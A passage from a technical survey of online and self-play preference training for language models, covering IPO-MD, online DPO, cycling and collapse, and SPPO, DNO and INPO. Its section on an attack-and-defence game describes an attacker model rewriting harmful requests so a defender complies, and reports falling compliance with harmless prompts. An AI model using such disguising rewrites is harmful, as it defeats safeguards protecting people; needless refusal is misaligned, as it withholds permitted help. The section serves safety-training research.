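where ū is the average of u under the mixture. Nash-MD-PG updates responses that the current policy generates, and IPO-MD updates responses that the mixture generates. At the fixed point, p(y ≻ m) − τu(y) is the same for every response. The bracket for IPO-MD is then zero, while the bracket for Nash-MD-PG is a constant that averages out.

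Calandriello and colleagues' formula for IPO-MD leaves out ū. They assume in their proof that the average of ∇log π(y) under the mixture is zero, but this holds only for samples from π itself. Without this term, the formula generally gives a nonzero update at the fixed point. The mistake affects neither the algorithm, which computes its gradient directly from the loss, nor the result about the fixed point.

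For text, IPO-MD has to use the same token-by-token approximation to the mixture as Nash-MD-PG. It also takes more compute per pair, because it runs the two models side by side to generate both responses, rather than only the opponent's.

### Online DPO settles elsewhere

DPO can use fresh pairs as well, but this doesn't generally lead to the equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues' gradient for the DPO loss implies that a policy with full support is a stationary point of online DPO only if every response satisfies

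p(y ≻ π) = Σ_{y'} π(y') σ( τ u(y) − τ u(y') )

The right side is the win rate that the policy's implicit Bradley–Terry scores predict for y against the policy's own responses. Online DPO can therefore stop only when these predictions match the true win rates.

At the Nash equilibrium, τu(y) − τu(y') equals the difference between the two responses' win rates. If there are only two responses and the judge prefers y₁ 90% of the time, that difference is 0.4. The scores would then give y₁ a σ(0.4), or 60%, chance of beating y₂, instead of 90%. Online DPO raises the odds of y₁ to 9^(1/τ) times their reference value, whereas at the equilibrium they are e^(0.4/τ) times that value. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, with two responses, the two targets differ unless the judge is indifferent.

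They do coincide in the three-response cycle with a uniform reference policy, because all the scores are equal and all the win rates are 1/2, so the cycle is a poor test for distinguishing the two methods. If Bradley–Terry holds, the usual RLHF solution is the solution of offline DPO and also a stationary point of online DPO.

When all the preferences are close to even, the two methods differ mainly in scale. In that case σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, and the stationary condition is approximately the equilibrium condition with τ/4 in place of τ. Online DPO therefore needs a τ about four times as large for a similar amount of regularisation. In the summarisation experiments below, the best values were τ = 5 for online DPO and τ = 1 for online IPO. These values fit the calculation, but the search tried only five widely spaced values.

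### The summarisation experiments

Calandriello and colleagues compared six online methods on summaries of news articles. The policies were T5X models with 770 million parameters, and all started from the same model, which had been trained to imitate good summaries. A preference model with 3 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, labelled the new pairs. The reinforcement-learning baseline instead used a score model of the same size.

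The other methods were online IPO, IPO-MD, online DPO, Nash-MD-PG and online SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). SLiC is similar to DPO, but its loss is zero once τ times the log-ratio difference reaches 1. Training lasted up to 30,000 steps. For each method, the researchers picked the settings and checkpoint that did best against a fixed reinforcement-learning policy, then repeated the training with three random seeds. To compare two methods, PaLM 2 judged their responses to 2,000 prompts for each of the nine pairings of seeds.

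The table gives the average win rate of the row method, with the standard deviation over the nine pairings in brackets, all in per cent.

| | IPO-MD | DPO | Nash-MD-PG | SLiC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5 (2.4) | 60.8 (3.8) | 62.1 (3.0) | 60.8 (2.5) | 79.1 (1.2) |
| IPO-MD | – | 60.0 (2.8) | 60.8 (2.6) | 59.4 (2.0) | 77.8 (0.4) |
| DPO | – | – | 52.0 (4.1) | 49.3 (4.0) | 72.7 (2.0) |
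| Nash-MD-PG | – | – | – | 47.9 (2.9) | 72.9 (2.0) |

Online IPO and IPO-MD performed about equally well, and clearly better than the other methods. The nine pairings reuse the same three runs per method, so they provide less evidence than nine independent comparisons, but the gaps of about ten points are large.

It is harder to say what caused them. Online IPO's lead over Nash-MD-PG might come from less noisy updates, since Online IPO and self-play have the same average gradient at the same τ. The experiment can't isolate that effect, because it had no Nash-MD-PG run with β = 0 and the two methods used very different settings. Online IPO used τ = 1, while Nash-MD-PG used τ = 0.008 and a learning rate about a third as high. The value 0.008 is below the stated search range, which began at 0.1, and matches the one in Munos and colleagues' earlier experiments.

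Online IPO's win rate is also hard to reconcile with τ = 1. If the loss uses the log-probabilities of whole responses, the equilibrium can change the starting model's odds between any two responses by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. That can raise the win rate against a fixed opponent by at most 24.5 percentage points, whoever the judge is. Online IPO beat the reinforcement-learning policy 79.1% of the time, so the starting model would have to beat that policy at least 54.6% of the time. This is unlikely, because the researchers had chosen the reinforcement-learning policy by its performance against the starting model. More probably, the trained policy moved further than the formula allows. The code may have rescaled the log-probabilities, for instance by averaging them over tokens as Ye and colleagues did. Calandriello and colleagues conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a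 Nash equilibrium than the other methods, but wins against five opponents are weak evidence for that.

Online IPO and online DPO performed similarly at small values of τ, but online IPO's win rate fell much faster at large values. This agrees with the stronger regularisation that the theory predicts. Runs with a larger τ also needed more steps to reach their best result.

Online IPO and online DPO both clearly outperformed their offline versions when compared against the starting model and against the reinforcement-learning policy. Calandriello and colleagues caution that the task strongly favoured online training, because the starting model already wrote summaries good enough to give useful pairs from the first step. The online methods also trained on prompts from the news dataset used in the evaluation, while the human comparisons came from Reddit, which may have widened the gap.

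The evidence for mixing is weaker than the evidence for fresh pairs. IPO-MD with β = 0.125 did no better than online IPO in the main comparison. But in a separate sweep at a lower learning rate, some mixing usually helped.

In later experiments by Zhou and colleagues with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts about safety, the choice of loss again mattered far more than the mixed opponent. Their online IPO with approximately uniform pairs won 72.8% of comparisons against the reference policy, compared with 55.2% for Nash-MD-PG, and won 68% to 69% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD-PG. A version of Nash-MD that they built from the generalised IPO loss won 72.9% against the reference and beat online IPO only narrowly, in 52% to 54% of comparisons. The same model provided the training preferences and judged the results, so these figures measure success at the training task rather than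 agreement with people.

### IPO-MD in an attack-and-defence game

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) applies IPO-MD to two models with different goals. An attacker rewrites a request to disguise whether it is harmful, and a defender answers the rewritten version. A third model compares pairs of answers. On harmful requests, the better answer is the one that steers more safely away from the request, and on harmless requests it is the more helpful one. For the attacker, these criteria are swapped, so the better rewrite is the one that gets the defender to help with a harmful request or to steer away from a harmless one. Reversing the defender's preferences instead would also have rewarded the attacker for making the defender write gibberish. Each model plays a preference game against a copy of itself, under conditions set by the other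 model's current behaviour.

The experiments sampled from models whose weights were a moving average of past weights, because the software could not mix two models token by token. A moving average follows the policy instead of pulling it towards the reference. Once the policy stops changing, the average and the policy are identical, so in theory the stopping point is the one for β = 0, without the shift to τ/(1 − β). The printed loss multiplies the log-ratio by the regularisation strength of 0.1. If the code does the same, the effective strength is 0.01.

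The training reduced the share of adversarial prompts that produced harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B from 31.6% to 4.7% on the benchmark HarmBench and from 69.6% to 7.8% on WildJailbreak. The model also became somewhat more cautious, complying with 91.6% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, down from 100%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench figure fell from 25.0% to 9.6%, but compliance with such harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 78.8%.

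A version with the DPO loss and the same averaged sampling did about as well. On Qwen, it matched IPO-MD's 4.7% on HarmBench and reached 8.5% on WildJailbreak. Removing the moving average from this DPO version raised those rates to 19.9% and 49.5%, a much larger effect than the choice between the two losses. Paulus and colleagues suggest sampling from the averaged models makes training more stable. But the full method also returns the averaged models, so part of the benefit may come from averaging the weights rather than from the data those models generate.

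## Why policy-dependent data can make training cycle or collapse

If every response keeps some probability, online IPO can stop only at the Nash equilibrium, but training does not always get there. Each update changes which responses the model generates, and therefore which ones win in the next batch. If each batch changes the policy too much, the policy can repeatedly overshoot the equilibrium. If the preferences have a clear order, successive updates can instead reinforce one another until the policy gives the same response every time.

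### A model of repeated training

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies both failures in a simplified model. Training runs in rounds, and each round finds the exact minimum of the IPO loss. Two weights between 0 and 1 control how much a round depends on the current policy π_t:

- λ is the share of the sampled responses that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source π₀, so μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀.
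- α controls how closely the reference follows the current policy. The reference for the round is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α).

The closed form of offline IPO then gives the next policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) exp( p(y ≻ μ_t) / τ )

With α = 0 the reference never changes, and with α = 1 it is reset to the previous policy every round. The paper cites IPO-MD as a precedent for mixing the data, but IPO-MD forms a geometric mixture of two policies, while this model pools their samples.

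Setting π_{t+1} = π_t shows where the rounds can stop:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ μ) / ((1 − α)τ) ), where μ = λπ + (1 − λ)π₀

If all the data come from the current policy (λ = 1), the stopping point is the Nash equilibrium for regularisation strength (1 − α)τ. A reference that follows the policy therefore weakens the penalty over the long run. With α = 0.9, the regularisation strength falls to a tenth of τ. If λ is below 1, the stopping point is a best response to a mixture of the policy and the fixed source, and is generally not an equilibrium.

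### How a small deviation grows

In the three-response cycle, the uniform policy is the equilibrium. Suppose that both the reference and the fixed source are uniform too, and that the current policy deviates slightly from uniform, by d₁, d₂ and d₃, which sum to zero. For small deviations, one round of training changes d₁ to

α d₁ + (λa / 3τ) (d₂ − d₃)

and changes the other two in the same way, moving round the cycle. Here a is the margin by which each response beats the next, which is 0.4 in the example. The first term comes from the reference and keeps part of the old deviation. The second comes from the win rates, since y₁ does well when y₂ is common and badly when y₃ is common.

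The three differences d₂ − d₃, d₃ − d₁ and d₁ − d₂ form an arrow at right angles to the original deviation and √3 times as long. A round therefore keeps a share α of the deviation and adds a sideways push. In complex numbers, which describe rotation and stretching together, it multiplies the deviation by

α ± iλa / (√3τ)

The deviation grows if the squared magnitude of this number, α² + λ²a²/(3τ²), is greater than 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the policy then oscillates around the equilibrium from round to round instead of converging to it.

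With a fixed reference and fully on-policy data (α = 0 and λ = 1), the threshold is τ = a/√3, or about 0.23. At τ = 0.2, each round rotates the deviation by 90° and enlarges it by about 15%. After two rounds, it points the opposite way and is a third larger. The table shows the exact rounds from the same starting policy for two values of τ. The third column gives the win rate of the best single response against the policy trained with τ = 0.2.

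| Round | Policy, τ = 0.2 | Best response wins | Policy, τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 54% | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) |
| 1 | (0.33, 0.27, 0.40) | 53% | (0.33, 0.29, 0.38) |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.38, 0.37) | 55% | (0.30, 0.35, 0.35) |
| 3 | (0.33, 0.41, 0.25) | 56% | (0.33, 0.36, 0.31) |
| 4 | (0.45, 0.28, 0.28) | 57% | (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) |
| 8 | (0.51, 0.24, 0.25) | 61% | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) |
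| 16 | (0.57, 0.17, 0.26) | 66% | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

At τ = 0.2, each round's policy favours the response that would have beaten the previous round's policy. The swings eventually stop growing because win rates lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far one round can move the policy. The average policy over rounds 17 to 20 is about (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), which is close to the equilibrium, but none of the four individual policies is close to it.

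Mixing in fixed data dampens the swings. At τ = 0.2, the deviation shrinks once λ is below 0.87, so replacing 14% of the samples with uniform ones is enough to make it shrink. Uniform samples don't move the stopping point here, because the uniform policy is already the equilibrium, but samples from other fixed sources would.

Data from earlier rounds can help training converge without moving the equilibrium. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on a mixture of past datasets converges for a wider range of problems than retraining on the latest one. In the cycle, drawing half of each round's responses from the previous policy lowers the threshold from τ = 0.23 to τ = 0.2. Once the policy stops changing, the old and new data come from the same policy, so the stopping point is still the equilibrium.

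### Exact solutions and small steps

Overshooting is partly a result of solving each round exactly. Online mirror descent is a damped update that moves each response's logit only part of the way towards the exact solution:

new logit = (1 − ητ) × old logit + ητ × ( log π_ref(y) + p(y ≻ π_t)/τ )

*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) uses this partial move to bound a policy's distance from its best response by the length of its latest step. Solving the round exactly corresponds to ητ = 1, which gives a step size of η = 5 when τ = 0.2.

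In the cycle, a damped step multiplies a small deviation by (1 − ητ) ± iηa/√3. The deviation shrinks if η is below 2τ/(τ² + a²/3), which is about 4.3 at τ = 0.2. The table shows how much one step changes the deviation's size with and without the KL penalty.

| Step size η | Change with τ = 0.2 | Change with τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9% | +0.7% |
| 1 | −17% | +3% |
| 2 | −24% | +10% |
| 4 | −5% | +36% |
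| 4.5 | +4% | +44% |
| 5 (exact solution at τ = 0.2) | +15% | +53% |

Training converges here if each step is damped to move only 80% of the way to the exact solution, and it converges fastest at about 40%. Near this equilibrium the policy samples all three responses about equally often, so a gradient step of online IPO moves the logits in the same direction as a damped step. Taking one gradient step of online IPO per batch is therefore safer than solving each batch to completion.

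The damped update is also a case of repeated training, with α = 1 − ητ and a penalty of 1/η in each round. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* advises keeping α small for stability, which holds when τ stays the same. But if τ changes with α to keep the equilibrium fixed, a reference that follows the policy can help. With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, the rounds have the same equilibrium as with α = 0 and τ = 0.2, but they converge to it instead of circling.

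Without the penalty, nothing pulls the policy back towards the equilibrium, so training doesn't converge at any step size. The win rates push the policy at right angles to its deviation from the equilibrium. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) explains what happens in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium at which every option has positive probability. With infinitesimal steps, the policy would follow a closed curve around the equilibrium, but any finite step takes it outside that curve.

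Two theorems guarantee convergence for any preferences and any starting policy with full support, provided the penalty is positive and the steps are small enough. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) proves that with η at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), each damped step reduces the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at least a fraction ητ/2. At τ = 0.2 this allows η up to 0.37, less than a tenth of the local limit in the cycle.

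Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for general two-player zero-sum games. Their condition is η ≤ τ/L², where L measures how strongly one player's payoffs respond to changes in the other player's policy. In the preference game L is at most 1/2, so η can be as large as 4τ. Their version of the update takes slightly shorter steps for the same η, so at τ = 0.2 the largest allowed η, 0.8, corresponds to a damped step of about 0.69.

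A larger τ permits larger steps and faster convergence, but it also changes the equilibrium to which training converges. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that, in the game without a penalty, an opponent's possible gain against the regularised equilibrium is at most proportional to τ. The constant depends on the reference policy and can be large for text, where the reference policy gives many good responses extremely low probability.

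### When exact rounds are safe

Exact rounds also converge if the policy reacts weakly enough to its own data. Perdomo and colleagues call this retraining repeated risk minimisation. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the condition that the data's sensitivity to the model must be less than the loss's minimum curvature divided by its smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change. Convexity alone is not enough, because a model can improve on the current data and then lose more than it gained when the data shift.

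For repeated IPO, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the rounds converge to a single policy from any start with full support if

α + λ‖A‖ / (2τ) < 1

The matrix A contains the preference probabilities minus 1/2, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the three-response cycle, ‖A‖ is √3·a, so with α = 0 and λ = 1 the condition requires τ above 0.35. For τ between 0.23 and 0.35, small deviations shrink, but the theorem does not guarantee that large ones do.

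The condition becomes very strict when there are many responses. The paper bounds ‖A‖ by (K − 1)/2 for K responses. With a thousand responses and fully on-policy data, this bound would require τ of about 250, and the policy could then barely move from its reference. If each response is unevenly matched with at most d others, d replaces K − 1, which gives a better bound when most pairs are evenly matched.

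A different way of measuring distance removes the dependence on K. Take two policies and let s be the largest difference between their log-odds for any pair of responses. The absolute differences between their probabilities then sum to at most s/2. Let R be the most by which the gap between two responses' win rates can vary from one opposing response to another. Switching from one policy to the other as the opponent changes any such gap by at most Rs/4, so the rounds converge if

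α + λR / (4τ) < 1

In the cycle, y₁ does 0.4 better than y₂ when the opponent is y₁ or y₂, and 0.8 worse when it is y₃. R is therefore 1.2, and the condition requires τ above 0.3. R cannot exceed 2, so with a fixed reference any τ above 0.5 satisfies the condition, however many responses there are. At τ = 0.5, training can still change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to e², about 7.4. Many experiments use a much weaker penalty, such as τ = 0.1 or 0.008, for which neither condition gives a guarantee.

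With only two responses, the gap between their win rates is the same against every opponent, so R is zero and fresh data cannot cause oscillation. Cyclic preferences, which require at least three responses, drive the instability by making the gaps depend heavily on the opponent.

### Collapse onto one response

Preferences with a consistent order can cause the opposite problem. For any two responses y and y', let r_t be the log-odds of y against y' after t rounds, and r_ref their log-odds under the reference policy. The update rule gives

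r_{t+1} = α r_t + (1 − α) r_ref + ( p(y ≻ μ_t) − p(y' ≻ μ_t) ) / τ

If preferences are strongly transitive, a better response does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, so the last term is never negative. With α = 1, every round adds another advantage to the log-odds, and the earlier ones remain. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the policy then converges to always giving the best response, provided that some data come from a fixed source with full support and that the best response does strictly better than the next one against at least one opponent. A large τ slows this convergence but does not prevent it.

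With α below 1, the log-odds settle at r_ref plus the win-rate gap divided by (1 − α)τ. The policy never collapses completely, but it can come close. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, τ = 0.2 and all data come from the current policy. People prefer y₁ to y₂ 60% of the time, y₂ to y₃ also 60% and, as the Bradley–Terry model then predicts, y₁ to y₃ 69%.

| α | Long-run regularisation (1 − α)τ | Final policy |
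|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | (0.50, 0.31, 0.19) |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.66, 0.24, 0.09) |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | (0.993, 0.007, 0.000) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |

The paper also argues that the choice of reference policy makes little difference to this concentration, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. This is true for α = 1, but for any smaller α, r_ref remains in the final log-odds at full strength, so a good response that is extremely rare under the reference policy can stay rare.

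The role of on-policy data is less clear than the paper suggests. Its lower bound on the best response's final probability depends on λ through the product λ(1 − λ), which is zero when all the data come from the current policy (λ = 1). The bound is therefore uninformative in that case, and it cannot establish that more on-policy data always leads to more collapse. The factor λ does not follow from the update rule, which divides the whole win rate by τ. Without that factor, the bound would be stronger but would weaken steadily as λ grows.

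### When concentration is a fault

Developers often want training to concentrate the policy's output, as when a question has one correct answer. When preferences are strongly transitive and there is a clear winner, the collapse at α = 1 is convergence to the Nash equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty. The collapse is a problem if the developer wanted the penalty to keep some variety, because the moving reference removes the penalty's long-run effect.

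In the example above, a policy that always gives y₁ wins 57% of comparisons against the policy for α = 0. Gaining this modest advantage means that the 40% of people who prefer y₂ to y₁ almost never see y₂. This would be reasonable for a medical fact, but it may not be for a poem or a question about values.

Repeated rounds can also amplify errors in the judge. Suppose two responses are equally good, but a preference model favours one 51% to 49%. With α = 1 and τ = 0.2, each round adds 0.05 to the favoured response's log-odds. A policy that initially gives each response half the time will give the favoured one more than 99% of the time after 100 rounds. With α = 0, its share would stay at about 51%.

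If the judge is exactly indifferent between the two responses and they do equally well against all others, their odds stay at the reference value when α is below 1, so training preserves the reference policy's imbalance between them. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies the same limitation in DPO, which does not restore correct solutions that the reference policy under-represents. The paper modifies the objective so that rarer correct solutions gain more probability than common ones.

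If a policy concentrates its probability on a few responses early in training, it can also learn less later because it rarely samples alternatives. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how, in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a rapid early fall in entropy (a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability) can hinder exploration and stall learning. A small KL penalty towards a reference policy helped preserve entropy and made training more stable.

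*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell further when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with more off-policy updates, which use responses from an earlier version of the policy. Its responses also became less varied, and the rank correlation between entropy and one measure of variety was 0.89. These experiments used reinforcement learning rather than IPO, so they support the general concern about concentration but do not test the repeated-training model.

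### Simulations with human ratings

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* tests its predictions on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated 35,331 model responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers took prompts with at least four responses and picked four at random. For each pair, they chose one of the five attributes at random and used the function σ to turn the difference in scores into a preference probability.

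This produced 7,497 preference matrices, of which 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 contained a cycle. The researchers left out the remaining third, which fitted neither group. For each matrix they ran 3,000 rounds of exact IPO, starting from a uniform policy, with a uniform reference and fixed source.

On the cyclic matrices, the oscillations grew larger on average as α rose or τ fell. Their size varied widely between matrices, as one would expect if each has its own threshold. On the strongly transitive matrices, the same changes drove the final entropy towards zero. The main results plot λ/τ, but the researchers held λ at 0.5 and varied only τ, so these plots do not show the effect of λ.

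Separate runs that varied λ confirmed that more on-policy data strengthens oscillation on cyclic matrices. But on strongly transitive matrices it slightly raised the final entropy, contrary to the paper's general warning. This may be because a concentrated policy mostly produces comparisons between the best response and itself or its close rivals, and seldom generates the weaker responses against which the best one may have its largest advantage.

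Convergence, oscillation and collapse all still occurred when the exact probabilities in two example matrices were replaced with estimates from five simulated comparisons per pair, although the timing and size of the changes varied between samples. Each run kept the same estimates throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of fresh labelling noise in every round.

Many of the 118 cycles may come from the random choice of attributes, since one pair might be compared on correctness and the next on verbosity, so the count does not measure how often human preferences are cyclic. A higher score for verbosity or complexity does not necessarily mean a better answer. The simulations update four probabilities directly instead of training a language model, so they leave out the approximation errors and shared parameters that could make real training more or less stable.

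### DPO and a language-model run

Repeated DPO has the same two failures. In the three-response cycle, small deviations grow if α² + 16λ²a²/(3τ²) exceeds 1. With α = 0 and λ = 1, they grow when τ is below 0.92, a threshold four times that for IPO. This factor of four comes from the difference in scale between the two losses described earlier, so a developer who adjusts τ to get similar regularisation gets a similar threshold.

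The convergence guarantee for DPO is much weaker. With four responses, a uniform fixed source, α = 0 and λ = 0.5, it holds only for τ ≥ 128. In the HelpSteer simulations, DPO oscillated more as τ fell or λ rose, while α had little effect on the size of the oscillations. Lowering τ also had the strongest effect on concentration, and more on-policy data again raised the final entropy slightly.

In *COMAL*, Liu and colleagues simulated repeated IPO and repeated DPO on a slightly uneven cycle, using the previous policy as the reference in each round. IPO circled the equilibrium, and DPO jumped between policies that almost always gave one response. At their small step size of 0.3, each round of IPO enlarges a small deviation by only about 0.2%, so the deviation takes around 350 rounds to double. Real training runs usually have far fewer rounds.

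Liu and colleagues also trained the language model Qwen2-1.5B with repeated IPO, using an 8-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The run lasted up to 42 rounds, or seven passes through the prompts. The model improved quickly at first, then fell behind methods that penalised divergence from a more slowly changing reference, while its responses grew rapidly longer. Liu and colleagues interpret this as instability. However, the run's best and final checkpoints have identical win rates against three fixed baselines, which suggests that the final model was also the best one. The growing length may reflect a bias towards longer answers in the judge rather than a cycle.

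## Training in rounds: SPPO, DNO and INPO

Preference training for large models usually runs in rounds. Each round trains on a fixed batch of the latest policy's responses to perhaps 20,000 prompts. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this batched on-policy training. Separating generation, judging and training makes long jobs manageable. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the method, with each round taking three to four hours of generation, about two hours of judging and six to eight hours of training on four GPUs.

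The responses in a batch become out of date during a round, because after the first few updates the policy being trained is no longer the one that generated them. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues in which refreshing the sampler only every few updates worked as well as fully online training, but a round usually contains far more than a few updates.

### Why the average policy approaches equilibrium

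The self-play guarantee of Swamy and colleagues requires low regret, and a short proof extends it to the game with the KL penalty. Against the round-t policy π_t, a policy π earns p(π ≻ π_t) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). After T rounds, the regret is the extra amount that the best fixed policy would have earned in total, compared with what each π_t earned against itself. Let R be the regret divided by T, and let π̄ be the average policy, which picks one of the T policies at random for each response. For every rival π,

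p(π ≻ π̄) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − [ 1/2 − τ × average of KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) ] ≤ R

The first term is the rival's average win rate over the rounds, and the 1/2 appears because every policy wins half its comparisons with itself. The KL divergence is convex, so KL(π̄ ‖ π_ref) is at most the average of the individual divergences. Substituting this bound gives J(π, π̄) − 1/2 ≤ R. The duality gap is twice the largest value of J(π, π̄) − 1/2 over all rivals π, so it is at most 2R. Zhang and colleagues prove the result in this form.

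It remains to find a learner with low regret. Without the penalty, the multiplicative update of mirror descent has a total regret of at most D/η + ηT/8, where D is the largest KL divergence of any rival from the starting policy. Small steps take too long to reach the best policy, and large ones overreact to the latest opponent. The best compromise, η = √(8D/T), gives

DualGap(π̄) ≤ √(2D/T)

With three equally likely responses, D is log 3, and the bound falls to 0.1 after 220 rounds. After three rounds, a typical number for language models, it is 0.86. In the three-response cycle, even a policy that always gives y₁ has a smaller gap, 0.8. If a rival's favourite response has a starting probability of e⁻⁵⁰, which is not unusual for text, the bound takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 0.1.

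The bound also does not cover π_T, the model a developer would normally deploy. Rosset and colleagues accept that deploying the average is unrealistic and keep the policy that does best on validation data. They justify this partly by proving that each exact round produces a policy that beats its predecessor by at least KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η.

With cyclic preferences, a new policy can beat the previous one without being any closer to the equilibrium. In the earlier example of the three-response cycle, a mirror-descent step without the penalty moved the policy away from the equilibrium, yet the new policy wins 51.6% of comparisons with the old one.

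### SPPO: a target for every response

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) fits the multiplicative update directly. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from its logarithm:

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = η p(y ≻ π_t) − log Z

Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over responses from π_t. This requires an estimate p̂(y) of each response's win rate, which SPPO gets by comparing y with a handful of other samples. It also requires Z, for which SPPO substitutes a fixed guess, log Z = η/2:

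L_SPPO(π) = E[ ( log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η( p̂(y) − 1/2 ) )² ]

The guess is exact when every response wins half the time. Otherwise it is too low, so the target probabilities add up to more than 1. Suppose π_t gives two responses equally often and the judge prefers y₁ 90% of the time, so their win rates are 0.7 and 0.3. With η = 1, the target probabilities are 0.61 and 0.41, which is a small error. With η = 10, the target for y₁ is 3.7, which no policy can reach. The loss is then lowest when y₁ has probability 0.94, whereas the exact update gives 0.98.

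IPO and DPO avoid Z by subtracting one response's log-ratio from another's. Wu, Sun and colleagues object that this controls only the gap between the two. Training can widen the gap by making the loser less likely without making the winner more likely, as other researchers had observed with DPO. SPPO instead trains the model to raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's.

SPPO's theorem gives the average policy a duality gap of order 1/√T, but it assumes the exact Z, exact minimisation in every round and a step size of order 1/√T. The experiments used η/2 in place of log Z and a step size of 1,000. *S-SPPO* (2026) also criticises the size of the targets. It treats the win rate's distance from 1/2 as uncalibrated and adjusts it according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

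### DNO: clear winners and a stronger teacher

In theory, direct Nash optimisation (DNO) follows the same update but compares responses in pairs, so Z cancels. For each pair, the loss fits the policy's log-ratio difference to a target of σ(p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y' ≻ π_t)). Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this target never exceeds σ(1), about 0.73.

The practical version sets the target to 1 and trains only on pairs with a large difference in quality. The loss then becomes the DPO loss with π_t as the reference policy. Rosset and colleagues justify setting the target to 1 by multiplying the win rates and the penalty by the same constant, which leaves the exact update unchanged but pushes the targets closer to 1. For example, a lead of 0.5 in win rate gives a target of 0.62, and a constant of ten raises that target to 0.99. Tsai and colleagues point out that a large gap on a judge's rating scale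 is not the same as a large gap in win rate, so nobody knows how good the approximation is.

For each prompt, the policy generates five responses and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a teacher, generates a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo then rates all six together on a six-point scale. A winner needs a score of at least 5, and the loser must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner came from the policy. Each round also reuses up to 30% of the previous round's pairs, up to 15% of those from the round before that, and so on.

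DNO combines self-play with responses from a stronger teacher model. These responses give the policy examples that it might never produce itself, but part of any improvement then comes from imitating the teacher.

### INPO: a mirror-descent step from plain labels

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) keeps the penalty towards the original reference policy and needs neither win rates nor Z. Its target in each round is the online mirror-descent step on the regularised game:

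π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp( η p(y ≻ π_t) )

Zhang and colleagues write η for the inverse of the step size, so their formulas look different. For any candidate policy π, let

v(y) = log π(y) − (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) − ητ log π_ref(y)

Taking logarithms of the update and subtracting the equation for y' from the equation for y removes the rescaling constant. The exact next policy is therefore the only one that satisfies

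v(y) − v(y') = η [ p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y' ≻ π_t) ]

for every pair. Minimising the average squared difference between the two sides would find it, but the right side still contains win rates.

Because y and y' both come independently from π_t, yes-or-no labels can replace the win rates, as in offline IPO. Counting each pair in both orders then gives

L_INPO(π) = E[ ( v(y⁺) − v(y⁻) − η/2 )² ]

INPO's loss is the IPO loss with π_t as the data source, 1/η as the regularisation strength and a geometric mixture of π_t and π_ref as the reference. Nash-MD and IPO-MD have to sample from such a mixture, which they can do only approximately for text. INPO samples only from π_t and uses the mixture exactly, because it needs only the log-probabilities of complete responses under π_t and π_ref.

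Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which assume that |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| is at most B for every response and every policy that training can reach. Let C be the larger of Bτ and 1. With a suitable constant step size, the average policy's duality gap shrinks in proportion to C/√T. For the latest policy, each step satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 8C²η²

and decreasing steps of η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)) lead to

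KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C² / ( τ² (T + 1) )

The bounded-ratio assumption holds automatically if every step is exact and training starts from π_ref. As with Nash-MD, the odds between any two responses then stay within a factor of e^(1/τ) of their reference values, so B is at most 1/τ and C is 1 for any τ up to 1. The assumption matters for a neural network because its steps can overshoot.

With C = 1, the bound is four times that of Nash-MD. For τ = 0.2, the bound is 200 after three rounds, even though the reference policy is at most 2.5 from the equilibrium. The bound drops below 2.5 only after about 320 rounds. The theorem shows that the final policy eventually converges, but it cannot explain the results of a three-round run.

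### What the 2024 experiments measured

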